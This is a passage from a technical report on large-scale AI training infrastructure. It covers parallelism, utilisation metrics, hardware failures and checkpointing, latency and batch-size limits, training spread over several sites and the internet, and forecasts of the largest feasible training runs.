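| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, for its own part of the batch | Gradients | Once per batch |
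| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a sparse model | Tokens | To the experts and back, in every sparse layer |

Meta used the first three to train Llama 3.1 405B. The eight GPUs in each server split each matrix, a group of 16 servers divided the layers among them, and Meta ran 128 copies of this group, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

The traffic from each form of parallelism can be estimated from Meta's published model dimensions. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, tensor parallelism transfers about 270 megabytes in each exchange of partial results. With four exchanges in each of 126 layers, the total is 135 gigabytes. If each server held one unbroken block of layers, pipeline parallelism would send 270 megabytes across each of 15 boundaries, once forwards and once backwards, for a total of 8 gigabytes. Data parallelism sends about 13 gigabytes of gradients per GPU, but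 only once per batch, or roughly every 6.5 seconds.

Communication between GPUs also slows with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster spread over several neighbouring buildings. The delay between racks in the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. So developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fastest, and use data parallelism over the longest distances.

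Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, the main kind of sparse model. Part of each layer in these models consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so the chips have to send each token's data to its experts and back. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), an Nvidia report, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3 without optimisation.

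### Where chips wait

Communication adds no time if the chip can do other work meanwhile. In data parallelism, a chip can send the gradients of the last layers while it calculates those of earlier ones, but in tensor parallelism it usually needs partial results from other chips before it can continue. Engineers call communication that doesn't overlap with calculation "exposed". Sparse models have more exposed communication because they do little arithmetic per token that could overlap with it.

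A pipeline also has idle time at the beginning and end of each batch. The last server has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it. The backward pass runs from the last server to the first, so at the end of the batch the last server finishes early and waits for the others. To shorten the wait, developers cut the batch into micro-batches and give each chip several separate slices of the model instead of one block. The idle time, relative to the time spent working, is

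(stages − 1) ÷ (slices per chip × micro-batches).

Meta used 16 pipeline stages and appears to have used eight slices per GPU, each a single layer. On 8,192 GPUs, each copy of the model received 32 sequences per batch. If each sequence was one micro-batch, the idle time was 15 ÷ (8 × 32), or 6%. On 16,384 GPUs there were twice as many copies, so each received 16 sequences and the idle time doubled to 12%. That alone would lower utilisation from 43% to 41%, which is the fall Meta reported. The drawback of the extra slices is that activations cross between servers about eight times as often.

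Meta could have avoided this loss by doubling the batch size, but beyond a certain point, adding tokens to a batch improves the model less and less. Epoch AI also uses this limit to estimate the maximum size of a training run.

In sparse models, chips whose experts get fewer tokens have to wait for the chip with the busiest expert. If the busiest expert gets 150 tokens and the average one gets 100, the average expert's chip is idle for a third of the time. Developers can train the router to spread tokens more evenly, or drop some of the busy experts' tokens.

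One slow chip can hold up all the others, because a batch ends only when every chip has finished. If each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stalling during a batch, stalls delay 15% of batches with 16,000 chips and 80% with 160,000. Heat also slows chips. Meta saw throughput vary by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

Memory limits also slow training, but less directly. If activations don't fit, the chips have to discard and recompute them. Korthikanti and colleagues found that doing this for the whole model made training take 30% to 40% longer. They then discarded only the activations in attention that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. For GPT-3, this cuts activation memory by 70% and adds only 2.7% to the arithmetic.

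### What utilisation counts

Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model gave utilisation (MFU) its standard definition. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) writes it out in a form equivalent to

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) ÷ P,

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, Q the size of each head, T the sequence length and P the peak speed of all the chips together. The first term in the brackets is the rule of 6, and the second adds the arithmetic of attention. For Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8%. For a sparse model, N should include only the parameters that each token uses, as in *CCL-Bench 1.0*. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would inflate its utilisation about 18-fold.

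Hardware utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated work. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so an MFU of 42% corresponds to an HFU of about 56%. Korthikanti and colleagues raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2% on 2,240 of Nvidia's A100s, mainly by avoiding repeated work, which made training 29% faster. HFU would not have shown this improvement, because it would have stayed at about 55%.

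Reported efficiency also depends on which number format's peak speed is used. Nvidia reports 1,233e12 FLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 chips, which is 55% of the 16-bit peak that Reflection used for Beam but about 27% of the 8-bit peak. A run that does its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers can therefore look twice as efficient if the developer divides by the 16-bit peak.

### From Llama 3 to 100,000 chips

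Meta's 2024 account of training Llama 3.1 405B is still unusually detailed. Utilisation fell from the 43% and 41% already mentioned to 38% in a later stage with sequences of 131,072 tokens. During one 54-day window, the job stopped 466 times, and 47 of these stops were planned. Of the 419 unexpected stops, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU faults alone caused 59%. Engineers had to intervene much by hand only three times. The run made progress for more than 90% of the time, so interruptions took up at most 17 minutes each on average.

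Meta has since improved on this. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% effective training time for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours, with about 5 to 8 minutes lost each time. The job ran for about 83,000 GPU-hours per interruption, compared with 51,000 for Llama 3.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) give this share, called goodput, as 93%, compared with 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. But about 4.5% of the steps computed for Gemini 2.5 were repeats or work that engineers undid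 while debugging the model. Excluding those steps, goodput was about 89%.

| Run | Chips | Utilisation | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100s | 41% | Over 90% |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 GPUs | | 95–97% |
| Meta, short test | 98,000 H100s | 45% | 80% (estimate) |
| ByteDance | 9,600 GPUs | | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | | 93%, or 89% without repeats |
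| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 77% |

The 45% figure is Meta's reported 450e12 FLOP/s per GPU divided by the H100's 16-bit peak. It suggests that well-designed software can keep 98,000 GPUs about as busy as 16,000 when nothing breaks.

Beam's low utilisation is partly due to its sparse design. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, utilisation fell further, to 13.7%, in a later stage with sequences of about 32,000 tokens. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication, the operation in which chips come closest to their peak speed, took about 70% of the time for Llama 3.1 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Small experts mean small matrices, which leave part of the chip unused, and sorting tokens by expert adds about 9% to the time per layer even after optimisation. Sparse models can run much faster than Beam did, as Nvidia's 1,233e12 FLOP/s shows, but Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens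 evenly, which a real run can't count on.

Low utilisation can result from a good choice of model. Nvidia cites sparse models that cost about a tenth as much to train as dense models of the same quality, and a saving that large would be worth halving utilisation.

The earlier estimates for 100-day runs assumed 35% utilisation and no lost time. Llama 3.1 405B came close to this, with 41% utilisation and 90% goodput, which multiply to about 37%. For a run like Beam, the same assumption would overestimate compute by a factor of about 2.5.

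### The arithmetic of failure

If chips fail independently, a cluster with ten times as many chips has failures ten times as often. Llama 3's training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours. GPU faults alone came about every 5.3 hours, or once per 86,000 GPU-hours, which is within the range of 80,000 to 100,000 hours that *FFTrainer* (2025) gives for most commodity GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs has several GPU failures a day, even though each GPU fails only about once in ten years.

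To limit the damage, a run regularly saves a checkpoint. Saving often takes time, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose a checkpoint takes time d, the run saves one at every interval t, and failures are a time M apart on average. Saving costs a share d/t of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs t/(2M). The sum is smallest when

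t = √(2dM), and the loss is then √(2d/M).

Each failure also costs a restart time R, which adds R/M.

Suppose a cluster of 16,000 chips is interrupted every 3.1 hours on average (M), takes 10 seconds to save a checkpoint (d) and takes 5 minutes to restart (R). The save and restart times are illustrative. (Meta's storage could take in 2 terabytes a second, so a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint would take about 3 seconds to save under ideal conditions.) The best interval between checkpoints is then about 8 minutes. Checkpoints and repeated work take up 4.2% of the time and restarts take up 2.7%, which leaves about 93% for training.

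With 160,000 chips, M falls to 19 minutes.

| | 16,000 chips | 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 7.9 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Loss from checkpoints and repeated work | 4.2% | 13% |
| Loss from restarts | 2.7% | 27% |
| Total loss | 7% | 40% |

The formula is only approximate when losses are this large, partly because it ignores failures that happen during a restart. But it shows why restarts become the main loss as the number of chips grows. With ten times as many chips, the loss from restarts grows tenfold, while the loss from checkpoints grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Faster saving also reduces the loss from checkpoints. Wan and colleagues built a system for ByteDance that saves a copy after every batch, so a run repeats very little work after a failure. Saving takes less than 0.9% of the time.

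Restarts get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first batch after a restart can also take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If a restart took 10 minutes at 160,000 chips, restarts alone would take up 54% of the cluster's time.

Meta gives similar figures for 100,000 GPUs. It estimates one failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which could leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. The failure rate per GPU is almost three times that of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. If the larger cluster were as reliable per GPU as the smaller one, it would fail every 50 minutes, and restarts would take up to about 20% of the time. New equipment and a network spanning several buildings may explain some of the difference, but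 44% shouldn't be taken as typical of clusters this size.

The time lost also depends on how quickly engineers find the fault. Wan and colleagues report that when a failure produces a clear error message, detecting it takes about a minute and locating the faulty machine takes another 2 to 15 minutes. A job that hangs may give no sign until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. The worst faults are in chips that keep running but calculate wrongly, a problem called silent data corruption. Bad gradients from one chip spread to every copy of the model the next time the copies exchange gradients. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the chips responsible.

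Google now repeats any suspicious step immediately and compares the results, which identifies a faulty chip within minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of Gemini 2.5's steps for this reason, and 6% of those involved real corruption.

### Spare machines and partial restarts

The simplest way to shorten a restart is to keep spare machines ready. When Meta had to return all its GPUs and request a new set, finding replacements took up to five minutes, and keeping a few machines on standby removed most of that delay. Restarting only the part that failed saves more time. *MoFa* (2025), a model of training performance, gives average repair times of 141 seconds when only a process needs restarting and 307 seconds when the whole job does. In the example with 160,000 chips, going from 307 to 141 seconds would cut the loss from restarts from 28% to 13%.

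A run's goodput doesn't include the capacity set aside in spare machines. Google's Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 TPUs in blocks of 64, and optical switches can connect any of the blocks to one another. Jouppi and colleagues describe running four jobs of 2,048 TPUs, which leaves 16 blocks, or 11% of the machine, as substitutes. Without such switches, one broken host computer could hold up a job that needs the whole machine. If each of the 2,304 hosts worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time.

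A more radical change is to let the other copies of the model continue when a chip fails in one. Data parallelism makes this possible because every copy has the same parameters. The failed copy restarts, fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and rejoins. Suppose the run with 160,000 chips has 20 copies, and a failure stops all of them for one minute and the affected copy for another four. Restarts would then waste about 6.5% of chip time instead of 27%. Most of the repeated work would disappear too, because the healthy copies don't go back to a checkpoint.

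Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way. A local failure delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more for finding healthy replacements, and the run continued at about 97% of its normal speed during repairs. Rare failures of this system accounted for about half of the 6.6% of time that Google lost.

Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar system with 98,000 H100s in 12 copies. They estimate that it would raise the effective share from 44% to 80%:

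(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%.

Out of every 18 minutes, the run works normally for 8, runs on 11 of its 12 copies for 7, and stops completely for 3. (The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) The 3-minute figure depends on two software fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. The stalls Meta measured add up to almost 5 minutes, which would give about 72%.

Leaving out a copy reduces the data in some batches, which might harm the model. Meta tested this by training models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removing copies. It found no lasting difference in quality, but these models were far smaller than ones with trillions of parameters. Memory also limits the number of copies. With more copies, each failure takes out fewer chips, but each copy must fit in the memory of fewer chips, so Meta settled on 10 to 20 copies.

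Evidence for still larger clusters comes from simulation. *SPARe* (2026) combines checkpoints with redundant work on a simulated cluster of 600,000 H100s, and reports a 40% to 50% improvement in training time over both checkpoints alone and simple duplication. *FailBench* (2026) notes that no published study had compared recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures. The goodput figures from Meta, Google and ByteDance therefore show what each company achieved but can't be used to rank their methods.

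### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less fully

In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, and memory speed limits how fast they can do this. Processing many attempts together helps because the chip can use each fetch of the parameters for all of them. But each attempt also needs its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the tokens so far. Patel and Singh explain that attention therefore stays limited by memory however many attempts the chip processes together.

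Longer attempts also take up more memory, so fewer fit at once. Patel and Singh estimate that the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model take 140 gigabytes, and that each attempt needs a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens or 43 gigabytes at 128,000. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so after loading the parameters it has room for about 380 short attempts but only 11 long ones. With 11 attempts at once, a chip that must do 333 operations per byte to reach its peak speed would reach at most about 3% of that peak, even before counting the time spent on the caches.

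Attempts also differ in length. If a server starts 100 attempts together, and 99 end after 2,000 tokens while one runs to 20,000, the server works on a single attempt for most of the time. Reasoning models make this worse. Gemini 2.5, for example, can run tens of thousands of forward passes of thinking before it answers. Running code or using other tools adds further waits. A developer can keep the chips busier by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but some attempts then come from an outdated version of the model.

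The utilisation reported for reinforcement learning can be much higher than the chips' average over the whole run. *Planner-R1* (2025) says that the figure from verl, a software framework for reinforcement learning, covers only the updates to the parameters, not the writing of attempts. If updates take 20% of the time at 40% utilisation and writing takes the other 80% at 5%, the framework would report 40%, while the chips averaged 12%. Estimates of a model's training compute based on the number of chips and days therefore need a much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

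## Can one training run keep growing, or be spread over several sites?

A training run of fixed length can't grow forever by adding chips, because the chips must update the model many times in sequence and each update takes a minimum time. Published estimates of this limit range from 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, at least 6,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Utilisation may start to fall at about 2e28 FLOP. Spreading a run over distant sites looks affordable for a company that lays its own fibre between them. The largest known run over the public internet used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4.

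### Why larger batches stop helping

Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so updates have to run one after another, however many chips there are. Extra chips can instead split a larger batch within each update. Averaging over more text makes the gradient more accurate, so the model needs fewer updates. But once the gradient is accurate, more text hardly improves it.

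Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per update = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size).

The noise scale measures how much gradients differ from one piece of text to another. If the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, doubling it cuts the number of updates by 45% and uses only 9% more text. If the batch is already ten times the noise scale, doubling it cuts the number of updates by less than 5% and nearly doubles the text, and therefore the compute.

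The batch size at which the returns start to fall quickly is the critical batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that it grows as runs get larger, mostly because they use more training data. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit for a model with 302 million parameters:

critical batch size = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47.

With 100 times as much data, the critical batch size is about 9 times as large, so the run still needs about 11 times as many updates.

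The formula agrees roughly with practice. For 10.4 billion tokens of training data, it gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports tests with that much data in which the loss stayed within 0.001 for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens and within 0.004 at 2 million. For the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 36 million tokens, and DeepSeek used batches of up to 63 million.

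The critical batch size also grows during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their 1-billion-parameter model reached slightly better loss than the original run and needed 43% fewer updates.

### Deriving the latency wall

Even with unlimited chips, an update takes some time. The layers of a model work in sequence, and at each layer the chips have to start a calculation and exchange partial results. Each of these steps has a latency, a delay of a few millionths of a second that remains however little data the chips handle. The shortest possible run therefore takes

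number of updates × minimum time per update.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works this out for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the Chinchilla study of 2022 found to make the best use of compute. A model with N parameters and a batch of B tokens then needs 20N ÷ B updates. In this simplified model, each layer does two matrix multiplications on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, so an update takes at least 4 × layers × latency. The largest model that fits into the available time has

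N = (duration × B) ÷ (80 × layers × latency).

With 120 layers, a latency of 9 microseconds and a batch of 4 million tokens, each update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. About 1.8 billion updates fit in three months, enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes about 2e31 FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.5 seconds per update, 1,500 times this minimum, so latency hardly matters for present runs. Because compute grows with the square of N, doubling the batch or the duration raises the cap fourfold, as does halving the latency or the number of layers.

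### Two estimates of the limit

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the latency wall at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. It allowed nine months of training instead of three and started from a batch of 60 million tokens, the rumoured figure for GPT-4, which it scaled with the cube root of model size. These assumptions alone would raise the cap enormously. But Epoch AI also assumed that larger models have more layers and that each layer adds a much longer delay, 290 to 440 microseconds instead of 36, mainly because messages between servers pass through several switches. The differences largely cancel, and the simpler estimate of 2e31 falls inside the range.

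Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's lower figure, 2e28 FLOP, is roughly the size at which they calculate that a three-month run on H100s starts to lose efficiency, because the chips can't move data fast enough. At 40% utilisation, such a run would need about 6 million H100s.

Splitting a calculation among more chips leaves each one a smaller piece. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them to an eighth, but cuts the data only to a quarter. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows and columns. The links between chips also become a bottleneck as the pieces shrink.

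Past 2e28 FLOP, adding chips still speeds up a training run, but less than proportionally. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work. At the latency wall, adding chips would no longer speed up the run.

For three-month runs of dense models, the table shows where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and it joins eight of them in an H100 server.

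| Assumption | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2e28 FLOP |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed everywhere and latencies ten times shorter | 5e31 FLOP |
| H100 servers as sold, but batch size grows with tokens^0.47 | 3e30 FLOP |

Nvidia's GB200 racks are part of the way to the third row, since NVLink joins all 72 of their GPUs. But faster chips also need more data. The H100's limit is lower than the older A100's (2e28 compared with 3e28) because its arithmetic improved more than its connections did. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly than any other measure of GPU performance since 2017, so a tenfold reduction is unlikely soon.

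The finding on batch size matters more because it raises the limit 150-fold with no change in hardware. Recent practice supports it, since DeepSeek's largest batches were about 16 times the 4 million tokens in the simple formula. An even steeper growth law, from DeepSeek's earlier research, would raise the limit to 3e33, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. All of these laws come from runs far smaller than the ones they would be used to predict.

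If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, a run would reach 2e28 FLOP in late 2027 and 3e30 in late 2030, so the lower figure could matter this decade. Developers could raise the limit by training for longer. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, training for nine months instead of three raises it ninefold, to about 2e29 FLOP. Models with fewer but wider layers would help too, though nobody has published good measurements of how much quality they lose.

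### The bandwidth that several sites need

A developer can divide a training run among several sites to draw power from several grids when no single grid can supply enough. Data parallelism is the natural way to do this, because the sites exchange gradients only once per update, while the more frequent exchanges within each layer stay inside a site.

Suppose the model has 10 trillion parameters and each gradient takes 2 bytes. One set of gradients is then 1.6e14 bits. Each site sends gradients for the others to add up and later passes on the totals, so about twice as much data crosses its connection:

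10e12 parameters × 16 bits × 2 = 3.2e14 bits per update.

If an update takes 10 seconds and the exchange can run the whole time while the chips keep calculating, the connection has to carry 32 terabits a second (Tbit/s). A single modern data-centre switch handles 51.2 Tbit/s. If the chips have to wait for the exchange, and the developer accepts a delay of only 5%, the exchange must finish in half a second, which requires 640 Tbit/s.

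Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies this reasoning to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. It divides 3.7 million GPUs among 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The GPUs would perform 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days, training a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run would need 1.8 million updates of 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, and exchanging the gradients over 6,000 Tbit/s connections takes another fifth of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take only 5% longer.

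The network would cost about $410 million, compared with at least $240 billion for the buildings and servers. More than half of the $410 million would pay for digging trenches, which cost the same however many fibres they hold.

The batch size is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from the results in *Power Lines*, but *Power Lines* also quotes an older fit that gives a batch of only about 360 million tokens for the same amount of data. Each update would then have to finish in about 1.5 seconds, and keeping the delay to 5% would require connections of about 22,000 Tbit/s. The network would cost roughly $800 million at Epoch AI's prices, still trivial compared with the cost of the data centres. But at the smallest site, the connections would use nearly all the servers' network ports.

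Distance itself is a minor obstacle, because the long-distance delay occurs once per update, not at every layer. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that even over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, a 300-day run could reach about 6e31 FLOP before latency limited it.

### Synchronising less often

A developer with slower connections can let each site train alone for many updates before the sites exchange results. If the sites in the 10-trillion-parameter example exchanged results after every 100 updates instead of after each one, average traffic would fall a hundredfold, to 0.32 Tbit/s.

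In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, every site starts from the same parameters and makes, say, 100 ordinary updates on its own data. Each site then calculates the total change in its parameters. The method averages these changes across the sites and treats the average as a gradient for one larger "outer" update. This update uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous outer updates. All sites continue from the result. Simply averaging the parameters instead gives a noticeably worse model.

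Between exchanges, however, the copies drift apart, and averaging them can lose some of what they learned separately. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares this to the interference when developers merge separately trained models. In a small experiment in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), two machines reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.1 when they synchronised at every update, 35.4 when they synchronised every 128 updates and 36.4 when they synchronised every 512. With four machines, though, synchronising every 128 updates gave a better result than synchronising at every update, so small differences in such tests mean little.

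Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites measurements in which using eight sites instead of one did as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as one site to reach the same quality, and 10,000 would need 6 times as much. A company that can afford fast fibre therefore has good reason to synchronise at every update and accept the 5% delay.

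DiLoCo reduces average traffic but still sends all of it at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, while the chips continue training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version from Google, in which the sites also don't wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. A group that fails can rejoin later.

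Google tested this with eight groups of chips, on dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and sparse models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. Benchmark scores were about the same as with ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, goodput was 88%, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could drop failed groups.

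These results look better than the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI cites. The method has improved, but benchmark averages also might not show a moderate loss of training efficiency. The longest of these tests used about 3e22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated total for Grok 4. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* argues that the comparison becomes more favourable as models grow, but nobody has published a test near the size of the largest runs.

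Loose synchronisation also lets a developer borrow chips that are free for only part of the day. When Google doubled the number of groups for part of a run, keeping total compute the same, training with Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time. Training with ordinary data parallelism was no faster, because adding and removing chips took too long.

### Linked company campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. The two cases raise different problems for oversight. The companies have dedicated fibre, identical chips and full control over every site.

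Gemini 2.5 is probably the largest documented training run spread over several data centres, although these were nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. Google has not published how much compute it used. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The test shows that the method works over that distance, but not that a developer could keep it running for months with millions of chips.

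Microsoft plans to connect its large AI sites, including Fairwater Wisconsin, in a network built for training across distant regions. Two or three sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin at its planned 2.3 gigawatts would give one run more power than any single campus in Epoch AI's ranking.

Developers will probably still fill single campuses before spreading runs over several sites. A run over several sites has more connections that can fail, and the fibre needs permits in every state it crosses. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to spread runs mainly when they need more than about 10 gigawatts, with sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

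### Training over the public internet

Home connections are far too slow for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 8 days per update, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Projects that train over the internet therefore combine DiLoCo with compression. They send the change to each weight as a 4-bit or 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later.

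INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model by the company Prime Intellect, used 8-bit numbers and synchronised every 100 updates. Its machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, which anyone could join without approval. Its method, set out in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), adds stronger compression to DiLoCo. The finished model did about as well as some models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, but these included Llama 2, from 2023, and the training data differed.

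Every participant in a DiLoCo run needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, avoids this requirement with pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the layers. The machines must communicate more often, but as a model gets wider, the amount of arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data they exchange. Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 machines that joined and left during the run, most of them with consumer GPUs. The machines processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same total computing power would have.

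The last column below uses the rule of 6.

| Run | Participants | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 |
| Covenant-72B | Open to anyone | 72 billion | About 1 trillion | 4e23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Open to anyone | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 |

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as that of frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five to six years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, and thinks the main obstacle is gathering enough chips, not bandwidth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP/s, which over 100 days would be enough for a run about the size of GPT-4's. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has about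 $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI chips might support a run of 3e27 FLOP, but investors would need a reason not to build a data centre, which would use the chips more efficiently.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate attempts can work on separate problems and send back only the finished text, without exchanging gradients. An attempt of 20,000 tokens takes up about 80 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, while the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The machines occasionally need updated parameters, which take about nine minutes to arrive over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. They can keep generating with the old version during the transfer, because training still works with attempts from a model that is two to five updates out of date.

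In reinforcement learning, only the machines that update the model's parameters have to be closely connected. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on attempts at problems collected over the internet from more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the parameters.

Long attempts also limit how many updates a run can make one after another. At 100 tokens a second, a 20,000-token attempt takes 200 seconds, so a run that waited for each set of attempts before updating the model could make only about 43,000 updates in 100 days. Using attempts from a slightly older version of the model relaxes this limit.

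A developer that has a cluster may still be better off using it for reinforcement learning, even though the work is easy to spread over several sites. Prime Intellect ran its next and larger reinforcement-learning project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

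## Which limit binds first, and what follows for forecasts?

In late 2026, chip supply limits AI compute more than electricity or money does. For 2030, the three limits look too close to tell which will bind first. Rough estimates based on each limit put the largest training run at 7e28 to 1.1e29 FLOP, about 150 to 220 times the estimate for Grok 4. Training compute would then grow a little over threefold a year from 2025 to 2030, instead of fivefold. Plausible values for the largest run range from 2e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

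### Two earlier forecasts

In 2018 OpenAI researchers found that the compute behind record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. To estimate how long that could last, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, priced the trend at what Google charged for its TPUs. The largest model on the trend would cost $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027.

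A calculation based on chip supply gave a similar answer. Lohn and Musser assumed that about 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year, which they thought was too high, and calculated that by December 2025 training a single model would need all the processors in all data centres for three years. A tenfold error would have moved that date by only a year, because the compute needed was projected to grow so quickly. They suspected that coordinating so many processors was the hardest problem.

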